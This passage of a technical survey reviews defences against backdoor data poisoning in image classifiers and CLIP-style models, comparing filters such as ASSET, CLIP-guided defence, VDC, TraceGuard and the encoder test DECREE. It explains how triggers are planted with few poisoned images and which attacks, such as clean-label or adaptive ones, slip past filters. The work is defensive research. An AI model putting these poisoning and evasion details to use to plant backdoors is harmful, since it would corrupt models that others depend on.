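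The final networks were good but not as good as with a clean set. Against three attacks on CIFAR-10, the random start gave attack success rates below 2%, close to the results with a clean set of 5% of the data. Against the patch trigger, the rate was 11.3%, compared with 1.1% with the clean set. Mu and colleagues explain that a visible patch can plant a backdoor with very few images and that their ranking doesn't remove every one. If it let through 1% of the 5,000 poisoned images, the final sample would have 50 of them. The gap was wider on traffic signs, where the same four attacks had success rates between 3.6% and 12.3% with a random start and below 2% with a clean set. (For a fifth attack, the paper's figures with and without the clean set are identical, which suggests that they come from a single run.) Mu and colleagues also set the size of the image alterations separately for each attack,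 which a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do.

An early error enters this loop through the second step. If the training sample includes marked airplanes, the repaired network relearns the pixel, its outputs on those images match the backdoored network's, and they rank as clean. The first step counteracts this in every round, and the results suggest that it succeeds for most triggers but only partly for the patch. The ranking can also remove clean images. If the repair makes the network worse at a difficult class, its outputs on that class change, and the ranking filters those images out as poisoned, which would further weaken the class in the next round. Accuracy on traffic signs is consistent with this. It was about 90% with a random start for three of the four attacks and about 94% with a clean set.

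*Mellivora Capensis* starts from a small set of clean examples and strengthens the backdoor, running its stages once instead of repeating them until the sets stop changing. Its first clean examples are the images whose predicted class changes most easily under perturbation, because the predictions for poisoned images are harder to change. A network that has unlearned these examples then sorts the data. A new network trains on the images sorted as clean, relabels those sorted as poisoned, and trains further on both together.

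The last stage recovers images that other filters discard, which may help explain the reported average attack success rate of close to 0.00% over eight attacks on four datasets. Even a clean network mistakes some triggered images for the target class through ordinary error. Training on airplane images that contain the trigger pixel but are correctly labelled "airplane" goes further than deleting them, because it teaches the network to ignore the pixel.

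It also creates another way for mistakes to put poison back into the data. If the first clean examples included poison, unlearning them would weaken the backdoor in the sorting network, and more poison would pass as clean. The new network would learn the trigger from that poison. It would then label as birds the marked airplanes that the sorting had correctly caught, and they would return to the training set with the attacker's label.

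## Features learned from the same data without class labels

The loops of training and filtering start with a network that has learned the attacker's labels, and many of their steps are meant to exploit or undo that. A defender can instead train on all of the suspect images without their labels. The grey pixel is still in 250 airplane pictures, but nothing in the training links it to the label "bird". The filter uses the labels only afterwards, to check whether each one fits its picture.

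### How a wrong label strengthens a trigger

Wang and colleagues explain the role of the labels with a linear classifier, which gives an image $x$ the score $w_c\cdot x$ for each class $c$. Suppose an attacker adds a pattern $\Delta$ to an airplane picture $x$ and labels it "bird", and training fits every example so that its given label beats every other class by at least $\tau$. Then

$$(w_{\text{bird}}-w_{\text{airplane}})\cdot(x+\Delta)\ \ge\ \tau$$

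If the classifier also gets the unmarked airplane right by the same margin, then

$$(w_{\text{airplane}}-w_{\text{bird}})\cdot x\ \ge\ \tau$$

and adding the two inequalities gives

$$(w_{\text{bird}}-w_{\text{airplane}})\cdot\Delta\ \ge\ 2\tau$$

So the pattern pulls toward "bird" with a strength of at least $2\tau$, while the picture's ordinary content pulls toward "airplane" with a strength of at least $\tau$. Wang and colleagues say only that this "loosely suggests" a stronger link for the pattern. They are right to be cautious, because the argument compares two lower bounds, and the real pull of the content could be much larger than $\tau$. But the first inequality alone gives the firmer result that the pattern must outweigh the picture's own content by at least $\tau$ in every marked picture that the classifier fits.

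The classifier has to use the pixel only because the marked airplane is mislabeled. If the label were "airplane", the image's ordinary content would be enough to fit that label.

### Matching altered copies

Wang and colleagues train their label-free network with SimCLR, a standard method of self-supervised learning (training on data without labels). For each batch of images, the method makes two randomly altered copies of every image, for example by cropping and recolouring, and computes a vector $z$ for each copy. The loss for copy $i$, whose partner is copy $i'$, is

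$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_{i'}/T)}{\sum_{j\ne i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/T)}$$

where the sum covers all the other copies in the batch and $T$ is a constant. The loss is low when the two copies of one picture have similar vectors and copies of different pictures don't. No label appears in it, so a marked airplane's vector should end up among those of other airplanes.

For each image, the filter then finds the $k$ training images with the most similar vectors and rejects the image if their most common label differs from its own. The marked airplane is labelled "bird" but its neighbours are mostly airplanes, so the filter rejects it. Wang and colleagues set $k$ to half the size of a class, or 2,500 on CIFAR-10, because they found that a large $k$ was more accurate. A large $k$ should also help if the marked airplanes do cluster together, since 250 of them cannot easily determine the most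 common label among 2,500 neighbours.

When 1,000 images (2% of CIFAR-10) were poisoned with a small noise patch, the vote rejected 96.8% of the poisoned images and about 11% of the clean ones. A second version, which compares an image's average similarity to each class, gave nearly the same result.

The 3.2% that got through amounts to 32 images, and a network trained on the filtered data still gave the attacker's class for 68.9% of triggered test images. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second step. If the filter rejects an image and the neighbours agree on another class more strongly than they do for 80% of the accepted images, the image goes back into the training set with the neighbours' label. The marked airplane returns as an "airplane" and counteracts the false link, as relabelled images do in *Mellivora Capensis*. Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately:

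| Steps applied | Clean images kept | Poisoned images kept with their wrong label | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 94.2% |
| Filtering only | 89.0% | 3.2% | 68.9% | 91.9% |
| Relabelling only | 100% | not reported | 79.8% | 94.1% |
| Filtering and relabelling | 89.0% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 92.4% |
| Filtering and relabelling, with an autoencoder in place of SimCLR | 22.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 51.2% |

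Neither filtering nor relabelling was enough alone. Filtering leaves a few dozen marked images labelled "bird" and no correctly labelled ones to counteract them. Relabelling corrects only the images on which the neighbours agree strongly, so the other marked images stay in the data as "birds". When the defender does both, the corrected images counteract the 32 that passed the filter, and would outnumber them many times over if most of the 968 rejected images were given the right label.

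The autoencoder in the last row, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, also trains without labels. However, its features group images so poorly by content that the filter rejected more than three quarters of the clean data. Leaving out the labels helps only if the network still learns what the images show.

Across four triggers, the full method reduced attack success to between 1.3% and 4.9%. The older filters did badly against the two triggers that covered the whole image, even though Wang and colleagues gave the filters the true target class. Attacks with those two triggers succeeded 100% and 68.9% of the time after activation clustering, and 97.4% and 63.5% of the time after the spectral signature filter.

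The label-free filter lowers accuracy even without an attack, from 94.5% to 91.7% on clean CIFAR-10, because the vote always rejects some unusual but correctly labelled pictures. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest first testing whether a dataset contains any poison. They also tested the filter against an attacker who knows the method and trains a similar network to plan against it. Attack success after the defence was 7.1% to 9.1% with a small patch but 33.4% to 37.9% with a large one. They describe the method as robust, but the large-patch result is weaker than that implies.

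### Decoupled training, and labels that return through a model

*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, from earlier in 2022, had already separated learning features from learning classes. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the defender first trains the network without labels and then uses the labels to fit a classifier on top of it. The defender removes the labels from the examples that are least credible according to the classifier, but keeps those examples in the data and continues training on the labelled and unlabelled examples together. The same process therefore filters the data and produces the final classifier.

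In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, decoupled training did at least as well as their method on all four triggers at the standard poison counts, with attack success between 0.7% and 1.5%. But when they added more poisoned images with one of the triggers, attack success against decoupled training rose to nearly 100%, while their method still worked with 10% of the dataset poisoned. They attribute the failure to repeated filtering, which can let in more poison each round, as in other growing loops. Their method filters only once. However, they were evaluating a competitor to their own method.

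A model trained on poisoned labels can also reintroduce them when it labels new data. In *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied self-training, in which a network labels new images and then learns from its own labels. They trained a network on a fifth of CIFAR-10, with 10% of that fifth poisoned, and had it label the rest. When the rest was clean, training on those labels alone cut attack success from 100% to 0.81%. When 10% of the rest had the trigger, attack success stayed at 100%, because the backdoored network gave those images the attacker's class.

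The researchers then used SimCLR features to produce the first round of labels. They sorted the images into ten clusters and named each cluster after its most common label, so a minority of wrong labels can't change a cluster's name. Attack success dropped to 0.92%, but accuracy also dropped, from 81.7% to 72.0%. They call the result preliminary, and it covers a single attack.

### Poison that does not need a wrong label

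These methods assume that poisoned examples are mislabelled. Clean-label poison passes the neighbour vote, because a marked bird image labelled "bird" has other birds as neighbours. Relabelling doesn't help either, since the label is already correct. Wang and colleagues tested only dirty-label poison.

A network trained without labels can also learn a trigger. SimCLR trains a network to match two copies of the same picture that have been randomly cropped and recoloured, so the network learns features that survive those changes. A trigger that survives them helps to match the copies, just as the shape of a wing does. If the attacker puts the trigger mostly on pictures of birds, the network may come to represent the trigger and birds in similar ways. A classifier later trained on those features will then have the backdoor, even if its own training labels are clean.

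*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10 by training networks without labels on poisoned data and then fitting only the last layer on clean labelled images. An attack called CTRL, with 1% of the whole dataset poisoned, succeeded 81.4% of the time in one table and 61.4% in another, both with SimCLR. Two visible patch triggers succeeded on only about 9% of triggered images, even though half of the target class had them. The rate in a network trained without poison was 1.8%.

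The training method also affects how often CTRL succeeds. On CIFAR-10, CTRL succeeded 39.7% of the time with BYOL, another method that compares altered copies, and only 15.9% with a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture. But on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the masked autoencoder was the second most vulnerable of the four methods, so a defender can't rely on the CIFAR-10 ranking to choose a safer method.

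### ASSET: pushing clean and poisoned examples apart

Pan and colleagues designed ASSET to filter poisoned data in all of these situations, with or without labels. It needs a set of trusted images, 1,000 in most tests, but they can be unlabeled. ASSET trains a separate detector network to lower a loss on the trusted images and raise the same loss on the suspect images. Most suspect images are clean and resemble the trusted ones, so the two objectives roughly cancel out for them. No trusted image has the trigger, so only the second objective affects the poisoned images, and their loss stays high.

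The loss measures how uneven the detector's class scores $f_1(x),\dots,f_m(x)$ are:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{var}}(x)=\frac1m\sum_{c=1}^{m}\big(f_c(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is their average. A clean image ends up with nearly equal scores for every class and a poisoned one with unequal scores. When the suspect data have labels, the upward push uses ordinary classification loss because it works faster.

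Pan and colleagues motivate the search for such a detector with a classical bound. If clean and poisoned images follow distributions $P$ and $Q$, the best possible detector has an error of $\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q))$, where TV, the total variation distance, equals 1 when the distributions don't overlap. If the trigger never occurs in clean images, a perfect detector exists, but the bound gives neither a method for finding it nor the number of examples needed.

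With only these two pushes, the method is weak when there is little poison. Each upward step acts on the average loss of a batch, and two or three marked airplanes hardly affect that average. With 5% of the dataset poisoned by a patch, this simple version caught 39.0% of the poison. Pan and colleagues therefore concentrate the poison inside every step, which goes as follows:

1. Lower the loss of the detector on a batch of trusted images.
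2. Pass the trusted batch and a batch of suspect images through the suspect model. Train a tiny network to output 0 on the trusted images and 1 on the suspect ones. Clean images get pulled both ways, so the tiny network is confident only about poisoned ones.
3. Keep the suspect images whose outputs stand out most from the rest of the batch.
4. Raise the loss of the detector on those images only.

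After the last step, the method sets aside the half of the data with the highest loss, fits a bell curve to the other half, and flags every image whose loss is very improbable under that curve. The defender doesn't need to know the poison rate, as long as it is below one half. Adding the concentration step raised detection in the same test from 39.0% to 99.5%.

The method still depends on the suspect model, because the tiny network takes that model's features as input. When the data have no labels, the suspect model is the network trained without labels. But its features only have to be good enough to pick out a few likely poisoned images per batch, and the detector then finds the rest.

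#### How it compares with older filters

Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with seven existing detectors in tests covering 56 attack settings, which vary the attack, the poison rate, the dataset and the way the model learns. In the supervised tests, a network trains from scratch on labelled data. In the transfer tests, a network already trained on ImageNet continues training on poisoned labelled data, either in all layers or only in the last. The table gives the average share of the poison each detector caught in the main comparisons.

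| Detector and what it looks at | Supervised, CIFAR-10 (7 attacks) | Self-supervised, CIFAR-10 (3 attacks) | Transfer, CIFAR-10 (4 attacks) | Transfer, STL-10 (4 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures: direction of greatest variation | 52% | 1% | 47% | 27% |
| SPECTRE: the same, after evening out clean variation | 68% | 1% | 70% | 39% |
| Activation clustering: small clusters | 49% | 18% | 30% | 18% |
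| Beatrix: how features vary together | 70% | 26% | 58% | 77% |
| ABL: unusually low loss early in training | 60% | 11% | 55% | 72% |
| STRIP: predictions that survive changes to the image | 40% | needs labels | 55% | 52% |
| Confusion training | 84% | needs labels | 64% | 94% |
| ASSET | 96% | 95% | 97% | 97% |

In the supervised tests, the gap between ASSET and confusion training comes from one attack, the clean-label attack Narcissus. Confusion training found more of the poison than ASSET in three of the seven attacks, but it found none of the 25 Narcissus images. ASSET found 23 of them, and attack success after retraining fell from 99.7% to 9.7%. Beatrix found three, and the other detectors found none. Pan and colleagues gave confusion training the same 1,000 trusted images as ASSET, half its standard number, which may have hurt its results.

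ASSET also worked better across different amounts of poison. With two triggers and between 25 and 25,000 poisoned images, it never left more than 17 of them in the data. When 25,000 images, half of the dataset, were poisoned, confusion training left all of them in.

The older detectors did worst without labels. Beatrix caught 73.4% of the CTRL poison but less than 3% of the poison with either patch trigger. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the patch attacks barely working, so the network responded to marked and clean images in much the same way. ASSET found more than 91% of the poison from each of the three attacks, so its comparison with trusted images can work even when the suspect model responds only weakly to the trigger. It also caught at least 91% of the poison with the other three label-free training methods on CIFAR-10, and at least 88% with all four on the ImageNet subset.

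In the transfer tests, plots of the features showed clean and poisoned images overlapping more than they do after training from scratch. Pan and colleagues think this is because the network starts with features learned elsewhere. They claim in the paper's summary that ASSET leads the best existing method by an average of 33.2 points, but the CIFAR-10 figures give a lead of 26.8 points over SPECTRE. On STL-10, a small dataset of larger photographs, confusion training was only 2.8 points behind ASSET. Against one trigger there, confusion training caught 98.7% of the poison, but the attack still succeeded 90.2% of the time. ASSET caught 99.6%, which cut the attack's success rate to 1.4%.

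ASSET needs only a few trusted images, but they must be clean. With ten trusted images, it caught 98.2% of the poison in the 5% patch test. With 1,000 trusted images, it caught 85.4% when one of them had the trigger and 0.16% when ten did. When trusted images contain the trigger, it gets the same downward push as ordinary content, so the method can't distinguish the two. The trusted images must also resemble the suspect ones. CIFAR-100 images worked almost as well as CIFAR-10 images, but with traffic signs as the trusted set, the method flagged every clean image and none of the poison.

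### Models trained on pictures and captions

CLIP models are trained on captions instead of class labels, and an attacker can use a caption much as they would use a label. Training gives a picture and its caption similar vectors and gives mismatched pairs different ones. If the pictures with a patch all have captions about bananas, the model can learn to connect the patch with bananas. Some defences check labels with a separate, pretrained CLIP model, but a defender who is training CLIP extracts features with the model under attack.

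Huang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on the 2.3 million captioned web pictures from CC3M that they could still download. They added a patch to 0.01% of the pictures, or about 230. A CLIP model classifies a photograph by comparing it with a sentence naming each class, such as "a photo of a banana". When they added the patch to the ImageNet test photographs, the model chose the banana sentence for 100% of them.

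The low poison rate makes these pictures easier to find. The trigger is a strong signal, so the marked pictures cluster together, far from the clean ones. Across the whole dataset, each would have many other marked pictures nearby. But in a random batch of 1,024 pictures, a marked picture has about a 90% chance of being the only one ($0.9999^{1023}\approx 0.90$). Its nearest neighbours are then clean pictures far away, while a clean picture has neighbours close by.

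Huang and colleagues measure this with standard scores for outliers. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from picture $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch. One of the scores, SLOF, compares that distance with the same distance for each of the neighbours:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

$N_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $q$, and $k$ is 16 in the main tests. If a marked picture's 16th neighbour is at a distance of 60 and each neighbour's own 16th neighbour is at a distance of 20, the marked picture scores 60/20 = 3. A picture in an evenly populated region scores about 1.

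With a ResNet-50 as the image network, SLOF had an AUROC between 0.971 and 0.9996 on ten attacks, of which the clean-label attack was the hardest to detect. Huang and colleagues' claim that existing backdoor detectors fail on CLIP is too strong, because Cognitive Distillation, which looks for the smallest part of a picture that gives the same output, scored above 0.95 on nine of the ten and failed only on the clean-label attack (0.487). With ViT-B/16, a transformer, SLOF was less reliable, with an AUROC between 0.715 and 0.985. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering with a ResNet-50 and then training any model on the remaining data.

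An AUROC near 1 still means many false alarms when poison is this rare. When SLOF catches 95% of the patch poison, it also flags 0.25% of the clean pictures, or about 5,750 for roughly 220 marked ones. At the same catch rate for the clean-label attack, it flags 11.2% of the clean pictures, or more than 250,000.

Huang and colleagues deleted the 10% of pictures that scored highest on a close variant of SLOF and retrained the ResNet-50 model. Attack success fell below 1% in seven of nine attacks, and to 9.6% and 15.0% in the other two. Accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most one point, although it was only 16% to 17% to begin with. One reason for the small change is that much of what the filter deletes is poor training data, such as placeholder pictures with a notice that an image is no longer available, still paired with the captions of the pictures they replaced.

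Being alone in the batch can't fully explain why marked pictures are detectable. At a 5% poison rate, a batch of 2,048 holds about 100 of them, more than enough to fill a neighbourhood of 16, yet the AUROC was 0.999. Huang and colleagues observe that the marked region is also less dense than the clean ones, which would help detection. At a 10% poison rate, the AUROC dropped to 0.630, and raising the neighbourhood size $k$ to 256 brought it back above 0.999.

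#### A backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also computed these scores for the original CC3M data, to which nobody had deliberately added poison. Many of the highest-scoring pictures were similar and had the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". There were 798 of them, about 0.03% of the dataset and three times the poison rate that was enough for a deliberate attack.

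They suspected that these pictures had accidentally planted a backdoor, so they searched for a pattern that would make the model match any photograph to the cake caption. One pattern worked on 92.4% of ImageNet test photographs with their own CLIP model, and another worked on 98.9% with a public model from the OpenCLIP project. As a control, they ran the same search for a sentence about great white sharks, and the two resulting patterns worked 45.4% and 13.1% of the time.

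The control is not quite a match, because the search for the cake pattern started from one of the birthday cake pictures and the search for the shark pattern started from random noise. Some of that 92.4% could also be ordinary recognition, since a model that sees a piece of birthday cake pasted on a photograph is partly right to pick a caption about birthday cake. Huang and colleagues counted the 798 copies in CC3M, but the OpenCLIP model trained on a larger collection, CC12M. The repeated pictures may well act as a trigger in both models, but retraining without them and repeating the search would test this more directly.

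## Features from a separately trained network

A network trained on the suspect images still learns from the attacker's images, even without their labels. An external feature extractor avoids this, and the defender doesn't have to train anything before filtering. One pass over the 50,250 images in the airplane dataset computes all the features, which don't change when the defender later deletes images.

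The price is that the extractor hasn't learned to amplify the trigger, whereas the suspect model has.

### Outliers and wrong labels

Features from a separately trained network can expose a poisoned example if they are far from the features of other images, or if the example's label doesn't match what the image shows.

If the extractor ignores the grey pixel completely, a marked airplane gets the same vector as the unmarked photograph. That vector lies among thousands of ordinary airplanes, so a filter that looks only for outliers misses it. A filter can still detect the image by comparing its label, "bird", with the labels of its nearest neighbours. If the marked airplanes are spread evenly among the 5,250 airplane pictures, about one of a marked image's 20 nearest neighbours is labelled "bird" and the other 19 are labelled "airplane", whereas a real bird's neighbours are mostly labelled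 "bird".

A filter that looks for outliers within each class can also find the marked airplanes, since they are 250 airplanes among 5,000 birds. But this still relies on label disagreement, because the filter uses the labels to form the classes. If the attacker had marked real birds and left their labels alone, an extractor that ignores the pixel would not expose them through either label disagreement or outlier detection.

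A defender can't tell an honest labelling mistake from an attack by label disagreement alone, but this matters little if they want to delete both.

The neighbour vote relies on the suspect labels, so if an attacker mislabelled most of the airplanes, the vote would flag the correctly labelled ones. A defender with a model that can name what is in a picture can instead compare each label with the model's answer.

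### CLIP-guided defence

Xu and colleagues use CLIP for this purpose. Given the names of the ten classes, CLIP assigns each image a probability for every class without any training on CIFAR-10. It gets 89.8% of CIFAR-10 right, so deleting every image whose label it disputes would cost thousands of clean images. Their defence therefore ranks the images, and it adds the suspect model as a second source of evidence:

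1. Train the suspect model on all of the data in the ordinary way, and keep a copy from after the fifth epoch.
2. Give each image $x$ with label $y$ two scores, $-\log p_{\text{CLIP}}(y\mid x)$ and $-\log p_{\text{suspect}}(y\mid x)$, the second from the fifth-epoch copy. Xu and colleagues call these entropy scores, but they are the usual cross-entropy loss on a single example. A high CLIP score means that the label doesn't fit the picture. A low score from the suspect model means that it learned the image unusually fast.
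3. Convert both scores to percentile ranks, so that the same thresholds can serve for every dataset.
4. Put an image in the triggered part $D_p$ if its CLIP score is in the top 10% or its suspect-model score is in the bottom 10%. Put it in the clean part $D_c$ if it is outside the top 20% and the bottom 20% respectively. Leave the remaining images out. (The paper also gives these thresholds the other way round, but then the two parts would overlap.)
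5. Repeat some images in the clean part until the classes have their original proportions.

A marked airplane labelled "bird" gets a high CLIP score, and a real bird with a strong trigger gets a low score from the suspect model.

Xu and colleagues then repair the suspect model instead of training a new one. They continue its training with the loss

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{D_c}\log p(y\mid x)\;+\;0.025\sum_{D_p}\log p(y\mid x)\;+\;0.0005\sum_{D_p}\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{CLIP}\,\Vert\,\text{model}\big)$$

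The left-hand term teaches the network the labels of the clean part. The middle term makes it unlearn the labels of the triggered part. The last term moves its predictions on the triggered part closer to CLIP's, with KL measuring the difference. With the clean part alone, the attacks still succeeded 86.3% of the time on average. Adding the unlearning term lowered this to 53.5%, and adding the last term as well lowered it to 0.1%.

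The sizes of the two parts help explain why. The triggered part always contains between 10% and 20% of the dataset, or 5,000 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, while the attacks in the main test poisoned 2,500. At least half of the "triggered" images are therefore clean, so strong unlearning would damage the network. CLIP's predictions for those clean images are mostly correct, so the network can learn from them instead.

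Xu and colleagues tested eleven attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows the average success rate for each type of attack, and includes two older defences that rely on only one kind of evidence.

| Type of attack | No defence | ABL: images that the suspect model learns fast | Decoupled training: features learned without labels | CLIP-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same trigger on every image, labels changed (2 attacks) | 96.8% | 2.8% | 51.3% | 0.0% |
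| Trigger varies between images, labels changed (4) | 97.1% | 67.0% | 26.2% | 0.3% |
| Clean-label (3) | 96.1% | 2.7% | 84.5% | 0.0% |
| Labels changed, images untouched (2) | 99.6% | 99.8% | 4.3% | 0.3% |

Of the two older defences, ABL can't detect poison that has no trigger for the suspect model to learn quickly, and decoupled training can't help when the labels are correct. Combining the two kinds of evidence handles both cases. Accuracy on ordinary images also rose from 91.7% without a defence to 93.2%.

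These attacks used ten times as much poison as the 250 airplanes. CLIP evaluates each image separately, so its half of the evidence should remain useful at lower poisoning rates. The other half depends on the suspect model having learned the trigger within five epochs, which is less certain when there are few poisoned examples. The defence also cannot show that a dataset is clean, because it assigns fixed percentages of the data to the triggered part whether or not there is any poison.

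The clean part can also serve as a trusted set. Xu and colleagues used it in four repair methods that normally need clean data. Three of them did better than with a fully clean 5% of the training set, probably because the clean part was far larger. I-BAU did worse, with an average attack success rate of 23.3% instead of 17.3%. Leftover poison is a likely cause, since I-BAU is very sensitive to a contaminated trusted set.

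### Asking questions about each picture

A multimodal language model, which answers questions about pictures in words, can check labels in more detail. *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes such a filter, the Versatile Data Cleanser. For each class, the language model GPT-3.5 writes questions with known expected answers, such as whether the object is designed to fly. The multimodal model InstructBLIP answers these questions and two general ones, such as a request to describe the image, for every picture with that label. The filter deletes the image if fewer than half of the answers fit the label. CIFAR-10 images get six questions each, so a marked airplane labelled "bird" stays only if at least three answers are right for a bird.

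With 4,500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the filter caught 99.91% of them on average over six triggers, and attack success after retraining averaged 1.63%. It flagged 2.75% of the clean images in each of the six attacks, because its answers about a clean image don't depend on what the attacker did to other images. Using a tenth as many poisoned images made almost no difference, because the filter needs only a picture and its label.

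The number of false alarms doesn't fall when there are fewer poisoned images. On the airplane data, the filter would delete about 1,375 clean images to remove 250 poisoned ones. False alarms are more common when classes resemble one another. On ten dog breeds, Zhu and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 4.12%, although the filter still caught 98.68% of the poisoned images.

They state that the method can't detect clean-label poison, because the label is correct. They reasonably expected wrong answers to become rarer as the models improved, but a better model would only be more certain that a marked image of a bird is correctly labeled.

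#### Captions that fit their pictures

By 2026, many attacks on models trained with pictures and text no longer used a visibly wrong caption. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested the Versatile Data Cleanser on 19 attack settings of this kind. It caught 46.9% of the poison on average and deleted 23.0% of the clean examples. Deleting the pairs that CLIP rates as least similar caught 36.5%. Both filters still caught over 97% of the poison when the attacker paired marked pictures with unrelated captions. Neither caught any poison from an attack that used plausible pairs to teach a model to confuse two concepts. The later filters *HMGIE* and MFBD also compare pictures with their text, so this kind of poison should be hard for them to catch too.

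*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) also reports that the CLIP scores of poisoned and clean pairs overlap substantially. Its filter, CASCADE, classifies a pair by its score alone only when the score is very high or very low. It then uses the pairs that are almost certainly poisoned to set the threshold for a finer test of the ambiguous ones. On CC3M, it flagged 5.79% of the clean pairs on average at a setting that caught all the poisoned ones.

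Li, Xiao and colleagues keep a ready-made CLIP model frozen but compare examples with one another. Their reasoning is that a few hundred examples can change a large model only if they push it in the same direction, and this repetition should be visible in the dataset even when every single pair looks innocent. One of their six measures generalises the neighbour vote from labels to captions:

$$S(i)=\frac1k\sum_{j\in N(i)} e(y_i)\cdot e(y_j)$$

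$N(i)$ contains the $k=10$ pictures most similar to picture $i$, and $e(y)$ is CLIP's vector for caption $y$. A low value means that similar pictures have quite different captions. Another measure is the frequency of the most common phrase in the caption. The filter, TraceGuard, ranks the whole dataset on each measure and uses the agreement between rankings to decide which examples to delete and how many.

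TraceGuard caught 98.4% of the poison on average and deleted 5.4% of the clean examples. Models trained on the remaining data had an attack success rate of at most 1% in 13 of the 19 settings. In one setting, TraceGuard caught 91.3% of the poison, but attack success was still 94.0%, compared with 93.1% before filtering. It also deleted 5% to 10% of the examples in datasets that contained no poison, and 20% of a clean dataset mixed from several sources. For one attack, it missed the poison at all four rates tested below 5%. Repetition is a useful third kind of evidence, but clean data also contain repetition, and small amounts of poison may not repeat enough to be detected.

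### When the extractor has a backdoor

All of these methods assume that nobody has tampered with the external network. An attacker can alter a public encoder (a network that turns pictures into vectors) and publish the altered version, or place poisoned pictures on the web, where the encoder's developers collect them. A backdoor can also arise by accident, as the birthday-cake captions in CC3M suggest.

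Building a classifier on an encoder and running an existing backdoor detector on it is an unreliable way to check the encoder. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) took an encoder whose backdoor targeted a picture of the digit one and built three classifiers on it, for house numbers, everyday objects and traffic signs. Two detectors found the backdoor in the house-number classifier but missed it in the other two, which had no class "one" for the trigger to lead to. A defender doesn't know the attacker's target, so they can't know which classifier to build.

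Feng and colleagues test the encoder itself. In a clean encoder, random pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.22, and stamping a trigger on them raised it to only 0.29. In an encoder with a backdoor for that trigger, it rose from 0.24 to 0.99, because the backdoor sends every triggered picture to nearly the same point. Their method, DECREE, therefore searches for the smallest patch that makes a set of clean pictures look alike to the encoder:

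$$\min_{m,t}\ \lVert m\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{average similarity of } E\big((1-m)\,x+m\,t\big)\ \ge\ \beta$$

Here $E$ is the encoder, $t$ is the pattern, $m$ is how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, and $\beta$ is the required level of similarity. The mask here marks the replaced pixels, whereas the mask in the paper marks the retained ones. A clean encoder should need a large patch, so if a small one is enough, the encoder probably has a backdoor. Feng and colleagues tested 444 encoders and report high accuracy even without access to the original training data. But they consider only image encoders and fixed triggers that work on every class, so a clean result doesn't rule out other backdoors.

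Later work has moved to larger models, including the multimodal language models that label-checking filters rely on. *EntropyScan* (2026) gives a method for deciding whether such a model has a backdoor, assuming the defender has its weights and a small set of clean examples. *HalluProbe* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't require poisoned data, knowledge of the trigger or further training.

Repairing a suspect encoder is harder than testing it. In *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) train a new network to copy the encoder's responses to clean pictures. Since those pictures don't contain the trigger, the copy should mostly not learn the encoder's response to it. Attack success fell from 80.87% to 27.51%, with a 6.35% drop in accuracy. Much of the backdoor remains, and the method needs clean data. For a defender who wants only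 features for a filter, replacing the encoder is easier. Xu and colleagues replaced CLIP with two other public models, SigLIP and ImageBind, and average attack success stayed at or below 2.3%.

#### What a backdoored extractor does to a filter

A backdoor in the extractor matters to a filter only if its trigger occurs in the suspect data. The damage then depends on which class the extractor associates with the trigger. Suppose the suspect data contains airplanes marked with a grey pixel and labelled "bird". If the extractor has learned to represent the grey pixel as "bird", the label check will miss these images. If it has learned to represent the pixel as "truck", the label "bird" will still look wrong.

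Xu and colleagues tested a backdoored CLIP, both with the same trigger as the dataset and with a different one. Neither trigger succeeded more than 0.6% of the time in the repaired model. They explain that the suspect model's score detects the dataset's trigger without CLIP's help. But that trigger was a simple fixed patch, the easiest kind for the score to detect, so the test doesn't show what would happen when CLIP shares the attacker's backdoor and the suspect model learns the trigger slowly.

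Feng and colleagues' similarity figures suggest a filter for dense clusters as a further safeguard. If a backdoored extractor maps all triggered pictures to almost the same point, 250 marked airplanes would form an unusually tight cluster, which the filter might catch even though the label check would miss it.

### Unfamiliar kinds of picture

An uncontaminated extractor can still perform poorly on the data being filtered. Xu and colleagues ran their defence on 17 datasets with three attacks each. It failed completely in one case, where an attack with changed labels still succeeded 100% of the time on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. CLIP classifies only 13.4% of those images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among ten digits. The defence reduced the success rates of the other two attacks on SVHN to 0.1% and 8.6%, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the suspect model's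 score.

Low accuracy alone doesn't explain the failure. The defence still held every attack to a success rate of 5% or less when random noise added to CLIP's outputs cut its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet to 7.5%. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so that is still fifteen times better than guessing. CLIP's accuracy relative to chance is a better guide to whether the defence will work. A defender can estimate it in advance by checking how often CLIP agrees with the suspect labels, as long as most of those labels are right.

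Random noise is also an easy test because it makes CLIP less certain about all images alike. A model that performs poorly on a kind of picture may instead make consistent mistakes, such as labeling every blurred 7 as a 1. The filter would then give all the real 7s high scores and remove clean images from that class, while the poisoned images would score lower and stay in the dataset. Clean accuracy on SVHN fell by 4.2 points under one attack, the largest loss among the datasets.

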